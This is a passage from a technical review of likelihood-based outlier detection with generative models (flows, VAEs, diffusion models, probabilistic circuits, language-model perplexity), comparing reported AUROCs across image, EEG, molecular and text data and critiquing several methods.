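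Dimming an image to a fifth of its brightness also cuts the variance of its pixel values to a twenty-fifth, so the test changes the image's simplicity as well as its brightness. But a background model is supposed to cancel this kind of difference.

The version with random errors scores 0.050 on normal images, slightly worse than the VAE's raw likelihood. Ren and colleagues reported 0.930 for the same two data sets with PixelCNN++. In other reruns, a likelihood ratio scored 0.479 with Glow and 0.851 with ResFlow. The score evidently depends as much on the model and training details as on the outliers.

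### Where the corrections make detection worse

Raw likelihood detects some outliers very well, and correcting it can make detection worse. Choi and colleagues trained a VAE on FashionMNIST, and its likelihood separated clothing from SVHN almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. Using the likelihood ratio instead reduced the AUROC to 0.624. When the outliers were images of a single colour, the AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.647.

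The compression score fails on random noise in some VAEs. With the CIFAR-10 VAE, raw likelihood detected noise perfectly, but the score had an AUROC of only 0.172 with PNG and 0.115 with JPEG2000. Noise hardly compresses, so its file takes about 8 bits per dimension. Subtracting such a large number more than cancelled the VAE's correct penalty for noise. With Glow, both versions of the score detected noise perfectly.

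Kim and Yoon's 2026 comparison is the most recent to rerun several of these scores together. All its likelihood-based scores use ResFlow. The last column uses only the ResNet-152 similarity that their own method, SPEM, uses to set its noise, without a generative model.

| Training data / outliers | Plain likelihood | Compression | Likelihood ratio | Several statistics | Pretrained similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
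| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.851 | 0.892 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.028 | 0.733 | 0.795 | 0.855 | 0.953 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.446 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.702 | 0.405 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.972 | 0.849 | 0.945 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.183 | 0.685 | 1.000 |
| MNIST / FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.087 | 0.992 | 1.000 |

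All three corrections greatly improve on raw likelihood when the outliers are house numbers. In the last row, however, raw likelihood already separates clothes from digits well, with an AUROC of 0.979. Compression lowers this to 0.341, and the likelihood ratio lowers it to 0.087. The compression correction relies on outliers being simpler than the training data. Clothes are more complex than digits and produce larger files, so subtracting the file size makes them look more normal.

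The score built from several statistics is the most consistent of the three, failing outright only on CIFAR-10 against CelebA. In the comparison's other three pairs, which use SVHN as training data, raw likelihood scored at least 0.995 and every correction scored at least 0.94.

### Choosing settings with outliers in hand

A likelihood ratio has settings, such as the share of random errors, and the obvious way to choose them is to see which ones detect outliers best. Ren and colleagues did this with separate outliers from those in the final tests. They used NotMNIST to choose the settings for the MNIST test, greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images for the SVHN test, and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the DNA test. But the two sets of outliers were not always very different. NotMNIST, for example, consists of single characters on a plain background, as MNIST does. Success on digits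 after tuning on letters doesn't tell us much about outliers of another kind.

In their main comparison, Choi and colleagues chose the ratio's settings by its AUROC on MNIST, then included MNIST among the test sets. This favours the ratio, a rival to their own method, so the MNIST result they report for it is, if anything, too high. Even so, with the best settings they found for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.002 against MNIST.

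Picking a compressor after looking at the results has the same effect as tuning. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, reporting only the best of the three compressors would suggest near-perfect detection, but a user who chose JPEG2000 would get a detector no better than chance. A fair test would fix the compressor, the type of damage and every threshold before anyone looked at the outliers.

The older literature also mixes incompatible numbers. Serrà and colleagues list AUROCs from several papers side by side, although those papers used different models and training procedures. For the typicality test, they list 0.420 on SVHN and 0.140 on MNIST. These values match the fractions of two-image batches that Nalisnick and colleagues' test flagged, which are not AUROCs.

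### Against classifier and pretrained features

In Kim and Yoon's comparison, pretrained similarity beats all the corrected scores in the table on nine of the ten pairs, including all three with SVHN as training data. The exception is FashionMNIST against MNIST, where the likelihood ratio scores 0.972 and similarity scores 0.945.

Corrected likelihoods already trailed some classifier-based methods in 2019. Serrà and colleagues collected results for outlier detection with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. When the outliers were house numbers from SVHN, their own score with Glow had an AUROC of 0.950, compared with 0.991 for a method based on distances between a classifier's features. The gap was much wider when the outliers were photographs of other objects from CIFAR-100. Their score had an AUROC of 0.736, compared with 0.933 for a classifier trained with examples of outliers. Such photographs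 are probably closer than house numbers to what a deployed image classifier would encounter.

These comparisons aren't entirely even, because the classifier had labels and the ResNet-152 had learned from the large labelled ImageNet collection, while some scores need only unlabelled examples. The ranking can reverse where suitable features are missing. On bacterial DNA, the distance-based method that had done so well on images scored 0.525, far below the likelihood ratio's 0.755. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because the new bacteria are closely related to the known ones.

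Density is still useful when the features are good, since Järve and colleagues' diffusion likelihood nearly matched the best detectors on CIFAR features. For images, the choice of features therefore seems to matter more than the choice of correction.

### Likelihoods from every part of a circuit

The scores above reduce an input to one number or a few. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) keeps many likelihoods for each input, using a model called a probabilistic circuit. Its lowest nodes each give the probability of a single variable, such as one pixel. Product nodes multiply the probabilities of separate groups of variables, and sum nodes take weighted averages of alternative probabilities for the same variables. The top node gives the likelihood of the whole input, and every other node gives an exact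 probability for some part of it.

The method collects the probabilities at selected nodes into a vector ℓ(x). For a batch of T inputs, it measures how far the average vector lies from its expected value m under the circuit:

D = ‖m − (1/T) Σ ℓ(xₜ)‖

For ordinary data, D² averages tr(Σ)/T, where Σ is the covariance matrix of ℓ(x). Both m and Σ can be computed exactly from the circuit, so one can set an approximate threshold without held-out data. The test relies on the guess that outliers change the average probability at some of the selected nodes. It cannot detect outliers that leave all of these averages unchanged.

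Bhumika K and colleagues trained circuits on one class from each of five tabular data sets and used the other classes as outliers. The table shows the share of outlier batches that each test flagged at a target false-alarm rate of 5%. The last column gives the results of a general-purpose test for differences between two samples.

| Inputs per batch | Circuit vector | Top-node likelihood | Typicality | Two-sample test |
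|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 9.0% | 11.9% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 27.6% | 35.2% | 68.1% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 54.2% | 60.8% | 97.9% |

The circuit vector detects outliers much better than the top-node likelihood on batches of 10 or more, but it is useless on single inputs because it flags outliers less often than the target false-alarm rate. Its advantage on small batches is also uncertain, because in a separate experiment that compared selections of nodes on the same data sets, the best selection flagged only 36.9% of the batches of 10.

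Large batches cause a different problem, false alarms, because the threshold shrinks as the batch size T grows while the circuit's errors stay the same size. With 1,000 inputs per batch, the test wrongly flagged 17.8% of ordinary batches from the tables, compared with 44.6% for the top-node likelihood and 80.7% for the two-sample test. On handwritten digits, the rate was also 17.8% when Bhumika K and colleagues shrank the images to 7 × 7 pixels, but 82.3% at the full 28 × 28. The test had correctly detected that the circuit's distribution differed from that of real digits, but this difference does not make the digits outliers.

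## Do diffusion models and language models fail in the same way?

Most of the evidence on likelihood inversion comes from flows, PixelCNN and VAEs, but diffusion models have since become the usual image generators. They also assign higher likelihood to simple inputs, even though their usual training loss isn't plain maximum likelihood. Language models work more like PixelCNN, since they predict each token from the tokens before it, but the results on text look less bad.

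### Likelihood from denoising errors

Training a diffusion model starts by mixing an image x with Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = α_t x + σ_t ε

As t goes from 0 to 1, α_t shrinks and σ_t grows until almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives x_t and t, and outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise. Its errors give a variational bound on the log-likelihood:

log q(x) ≥ C − ½ E[w(t) ‖ε − ε̂‖²]

The average is over random noise and random t. The weight w(t) is the rate at which the log of the signal-to-noise ratio α_t²/σ_t² falls, and C hardly depends on the image. An image therefore gets a high bound if the network can easily separate the noise from the image. This is easier for an image of clear sky than for one of gravel, even if the network was trained on many images of gravel.

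Developers often drop w(t) or replace it with other weights, so many diffusion models maximise a reweighted bound, as Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg note in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024). In a common schedule, with α_t = cos(πt/2) and σ_t = sin(πt/2), w(t) is about 32 times as large at t = 0.01 as at t = 0.5. A plain squared error counts both noise levels equally, so training puts less emphasis on getting the finest detail right. The weights matter because a real network has to trade errors at one noise level against errors at another, whereas a perfect denoiser would minimise the loss under any positive weights.

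The other likelihood comes from the probability-flow equation:

dx/dt = f(t) x − ½ g(t)² s(x, t)

Here f and g come from the noise schedule, and s is the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, which the network's noise estimate supplies. If the equation carries an image x₀ to a noise vector x₁, v is its right-hand side and n is the Gaussian density at the noise end, then

log q(x₀) = log n(x₁) + ∫ div v dt

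The volume term is the integral of the divergence, div v. Calculating the divergence exactly takes a lot of computation for large inputs, so researchers usually estimate it with random vectors.

With a perfect network, this path and the usual random denoising produce the same distribution of images. With a real network the distributions differ, so a diffusion model has two slightly different likelihoods. Karczewski and colleagues compared estimates of the two on 512 generated images from each of two CIFAR-10 models, one trained by maximum likelihood and one tuned for sample quality. The correlations were 0.996 and 0.999, so the choice of likelihood hardly affects how images are ranked, at least for a model's own samples.

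### The images that score highest

Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on 256 × 256 pixel ImageNet photographs. The model adds and removes noise in a compressed code of each image. They used its denoising loss, which approximates the variational bound, as an outlier score. The score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, but failed badly on a set of close-up textures.

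Li and colleagues added noise to images at steps 49, 98 and 147 of a 249-step schedule and used a diffusion model to remove it. The model often restored the textures accurately, although none of those images were in its training data. They conclude that diffusion models, like flows, are biased towards low-level correlations over content.

The restored images fit that explanation, but denoising textures well isn't necessarily a mistake. Photographs of zebras, knitwear and tree bark contain stripes, weaves and cracks. ImageNet also has classes for honeycombs and spider webs, so some of the texture images may barely count as outliers.

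In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) looked for the same preference within a single data set. They ranked CIFAR-10's test images by likelihood under several models and compared the rankings with two measures of simplicity: a small JPEG file and a small average difference between neighbouring pixels. The table shows the rank correlations. iGPT is a transformer that predicts the pixels of an image in order, as a language model predicts words.

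| Model | Small JPEG file | Small pixel differences | Diffusion model's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.76 | 0.49 | 1 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| iGPT | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The diffusion model was trained on a different data set, ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, and scored enlarged versions of the CIFAR-10 images. Its agreement with PixelCNN++ therefore can't come from training on the same images.

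Lu and colleagues tested whether simple images score well just because the training set contains many of them. They retrained some models on the tenth of CIFAR-10's training images with the lowest likelihood, and then on the single lowest image. After training on that one complicated image, iGPT still ranked the test images almost as before, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.94 at two points in training, compared with 0.89 and 0.84 for Glow. The training objective rewards only the likelihood of that one image, so the order of all the others must come from how the network generalises. They ran this test on autoregressive models and a flow, but not on a diffusion model.

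Karczewski and colleagues went looking for the most likely images a diffusion model can produce. An ordinary random sampler alternates between moving towards higher density and adding a little fresh noise. They left out the fresh noise, which gives

dx/dt = f(t) x − g(t)² s(x, t)

This is the probability-flow equation with the score term doubled. Sampling started from ordinary noisy samples and switched to this equation partway through. Switching while the noise was still strong produced blank images, switching at moderate noise produced cartoon-like drawings, and switching late produced blurry pictures. The training data contained no cartoons. On FFHQ-256, a collection of face images, the model's likelihood had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image, and simpler images scored higher.

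These images had much higher likelihoods than ordinary samples, yet the ordinary sampler almost never produced anything like them. This is good evidence that a model can have regions of high density with very little probability, which is the idea behind the typicality test. It doesn't show that images of house numbers or textures lie in those regions. The method also finds exact peaks only when the data are Gaussian, so it may have missed even more likely images.

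### Detectors that avoid raw likelihood

Järve and colleagues describe a complexity-corrected likelihood ratio by Goodier and Campbell, which is meant to cancel the effect of low-level image detail on a diffusion model's likelihood. It uses the same idea as subtracting a file size or a background model's score.

DiffPath, by Heng and colleagues, instead measures how quickly the score changes along the probability-flow path and how sharply the path bends. Järve and colleagues report that these measurements can separate ordinary images from outliers using a single general-purpose diffusion model, without retraining.

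*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found similar statistics less reliable. It plotted the size of the predicted noise, and of its change over time, for a model trained on CIFAR-10. The values for CIFAR-100 overlapped heavily with those for CIFAR-10, and the values for SVHN were lower, so a rule that flags high values would have accepted the SVHN images. A detector can handle the reversed order by learning the normal range of a statistic and flagging values on either side, but it can't do much about the overlap.

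Their own score, EigenScore, measures how uncertain the denoiser is. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one, and the spread of the candidates is

Cov(x | x_t) = σ_t² J

where J is the Jacobian of the denoiser. (Here the denoiser returns a clean image, and the noisy image is x plus noise of variance σ_t².) The eigenvalues of this matrix are the variances in a set of perpendicular directions. EigenScore adds up the largest few at several noise levels, standardises each sum against the training data, and treats a high total as a sign of an outlier. It ignores the small eigenvalues because, under heavy noise, most directions reflect only the noise. To avoid computing J, it nudges the noisy image slightly in opposite directions and compares the outputs.

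Shoushtari and colleagues report an AUROC up to 5% higher than the best competing method's, with good results even on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. They also argue that an ordinary denoiser is guaranteed to make larger errors on outliers than on ordinary data, but their proof shows only that it makes larger errors on outliers than a denoiser made for those outliers would.

A single Gaussian value shows the difference. Let the ordinary data have variance 1, the outliers 0.8 and the noise 1, all with mean zero. The best denoiser for the ordinary data halves the noisy value. Its mean squared error is 0.5 on ordinary data and 0.45 on outliers. A denoiser made for the outliers would get 0.444 on them, so the theorem holds, but the ordinary-data denoiser still has a lower error on outliers than on ordinary data. J is ½ for every input, so the covariance is always 0.5 and EigenScore can't separate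 the two groups. The case for EigenScore on images therefore depends on the experiments.

### Brain recordings and molecules

Outside image benchmarks, one recent study found a severe inversion and another found that likelihood mostly worked. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, studied electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They trained a flow-matching model, a close relative of a diffusion model that learns the velocity that carries noise to data. They computed its likelihood by following a path from the input to noise, as with the probability-flow equation. Each input was a two-second recording from 19 channels, sampled 100 times a second.

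The outliers were test recordings altered in ways that could plausibly happen in a hospital, such as using the wrong filter or sampling rate. The table shows AUROCs. The last column gives results for Signal in the Noise, a method that checks whether the end of the path looks like a sample of Gaussian noise.

| Change to the recording | Likelihood | Typicality | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
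| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| Fluctuations above 30 Hz removed | 0.246 | 0.649 | 0.986 |
| Fluctuations above 15 Hz removed | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.990 |
| Fluctuations below 8 Hz removed | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.872 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.942 |
| Different reference electrode (Cz) | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.998 |

The first three changes make the model's input smoother, and the smoothed recordings get higher likelihoods than the originals. The results on a second EEG data set were even more extreme, with an AUROC of 0.007 for the 15 Hz filter. Among the unaltered recordings, completely flat segments had the highest likelihood, much as Glow assigns high likelihood to blank grey images. More training data made likelihood worse at detecting the wrong sampling rate.

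Likelihood detects the new reference electrode very well, probably because the change moves the recording in a direction in which the training data never vary. An EEG voltage is a difference from some reference. The training recordings use the average of all 19 channels as the reference, so the channels add up to zero at every instant. With a single reference electrode, they no longer do. Density models can assign very low likelihood to this kind of change, as the full-covariance Gaussian seems to do with house numbers.

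Accepting the smoothed recordings would make a classifier that separates normal from abnormal EEGs much less accurate. The classifier was right 80.5% of the time on the original recordings, but its accuracy fell to 67.5% when Bomatter and Gouk added an equal number recorded at the wrong sampling rate. That implies about 54.5% accuracy on the altered recordings, where guessing would get 50%. Using Signal in the Noise to reject outliers brought the accuracy back to 80.7%. It rejected about half of the mixed set, roughly the share that should be rejected.

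Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025) got better results from likelihood in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*. Their inputs were three-dimensional structures of complexes, each a protein with a small molecule, the ligand, bound to it. They removed seven families of proteins from the training data and used them as outliers. They also computed likelihoods for a standard benchmark, whose complexes are moderately similar to the training data, and for a validation set of ordinary complexes. Likelihoods were generally lower for sets that resembled the training data less.

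The likelihoods also helped to predict where another model would fail. Graber and colleagues trained GEMS, a network that predicts how strongly a ligand binds, on the same complexes. Across eight sets, GEMS tended to make larger errors on those to which the diffusion model assigned lower likelihoods, with a correlation of −0.880 between median log-likelihood and mean absolute error.

That correlation leaves out the ninth set, the carbonic anhydrases, which had higher likelihoods than the training data. Their complexes are simpler, with fewer atoms in the ligand. The HIV proteases had the largest drop in likelihood, and the drugs that bind to them are typically large molecules. Ligand size could therefore explain part of the ordering that Graber and colleagues attribute to novelty. Larger ligands may also be harder for GEMS, which would strengthen the correlation with its errors.

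To catch the carbonic anhydrases, a combined detector adds 18 statistics of the probability-flow path, such as how far the path wanders and how abruptly it changes speed. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.951 on this family, but it needs examples of outliers because it compares a density fitted to ordinary complexes with one fitted to outliers. On a group of transporter proteins it scored only 0.639, while the best of five simpler detectors built on GEMS's internal features scored 0.919.

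The two studies seem to disagree mainly because they used different kinds of outlier. Filtering a recording lowers its entropy by removing variation, but otherwise leaves much of it intact. A new protein family usually has unfamiliar structure but isn't much simpler than the training data. Each study also includes a case that matches the other's result. The simple carbonic anhydrases caused an inversion, and the shuffled EEG channels didn't. Shuffling can't lower the entropy of the recordings, so under Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's decomposition it could cause an inversion only if the model fitted shuffled recordings better than ordinary ones.

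Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, also use likelihood to predict errors, but they include the prediction in the score. Their networks predict physical quantities, such as the later state of a wave from its initial state x. If ŷ is the network's prediction, a diffusion model trained on pairs of initial and later states gives the joint log-likelihood

log q(x, ŷ) = log q(x) + log q(ŷ | x)

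The second term should be low when the prediction doesn't fit the input, even if the input is familiar. On the wave problem, low joint likelihood was associated with large errors for all four network designs tested.

Most of the waves that this score flagged were rougher than the training waves, so complexity and novelty both lowered the likelihood. Smoother waves would be a harder test of outlier detection. They might matter less for this purpose, since a network may predict an unfamiliar but simple wave quite well. But the EEG classifier's accuracy collapsed on recordings that looked smoother, so relying on that is risky.

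### Perplexity and text

For a text of tokens w₁, …, w_T, people usually report a language model's likelihood as perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log q(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}))

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Flagging text with high perplexity applies Bishop's rule to the average log-probability per token.

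Averaging log-likelihood over tokens matters because the total favours short texts. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so a text can never be more likely than its opening words. Perplexity, which is based on the average, removes this advantage and may reverse it, since the first few tokens have little context and are often the hardest to predict. Short texts also have noisier averages, so one rare name can make an ordinary sentence look like an outlier.

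Perplexity doesn't remove the advantage of repetition. Suppose an odd phrase of ten tokens has a negative log-likelihood of 4 nats per token, which is a perplexity of 55. If the text repeats the phrase nine more times and the model has learned to copy, the later tokens might average only 0.1 nats each. The total is then 49 nats for 100 tokens, and the perplexity falls to 1.6, although the text has become stranger. Lu and colleagues also mention that repetitive strings with little meaning can get high likelihood.

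Language models also assign high likelihood to common phrases. A model trained on hospital notes may still find a website's cookie notice easier to predict than a note full of drug names and measurements. Like a house number, the notice is unfamiliar as a whole but consists of predictable parts. Ren and colleagues saw a related effect in DNA, where the likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C.

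Still, the language models that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on the Penn Treebank showed no inversion on average, even before any training on outliers. One plausible reason is that text on a new subject usually contains words and phrases that were rare in training, and the model gives each of them a low probability. An image of a house number has no such improbable parts, because the training photographs already contain similar smooth areas and edges. The average over several kinds of text could also hide failures on the most formulaic ones.

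When a developer has adapted a general language model to one kind of text, there is an obvious correction. The original, or base, model can serve as the background model in a likelihood ratio:

(1/T) [log q_tuned(w) − log q_base(w)]

In an invented example, a hospital note has a loss of 3 nats per token under the fine-tuned model and 4.5 under the base model, while a cookie notice has losses of 1.2 and 1. The fine-tuned model's perplexity is 20 on the note and 3.3 on the notice, so the notice looks far more normal. The log-likelihood ratio per token, which is the base model's loss minus the fine-tuned model's, is 1.5 for the note and −0.2 for the notice, so it correctly ranks the note as more normal. Repeated phrases should also score near zero, because both models can copy them from earlier in the text.

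The ratio measures how much fine-tuning helped with a text, which isn't quite the same as whether the text is familiar. If the base model has already seen many hospital notes, fine-tuning adds little and ordinary notes score near zero too. Fine-tuning also teaches the model the notes' layout and abbreviations, so a vet's note about a dog, written in the hospital's template, might gain almost as much as a note about a patient.
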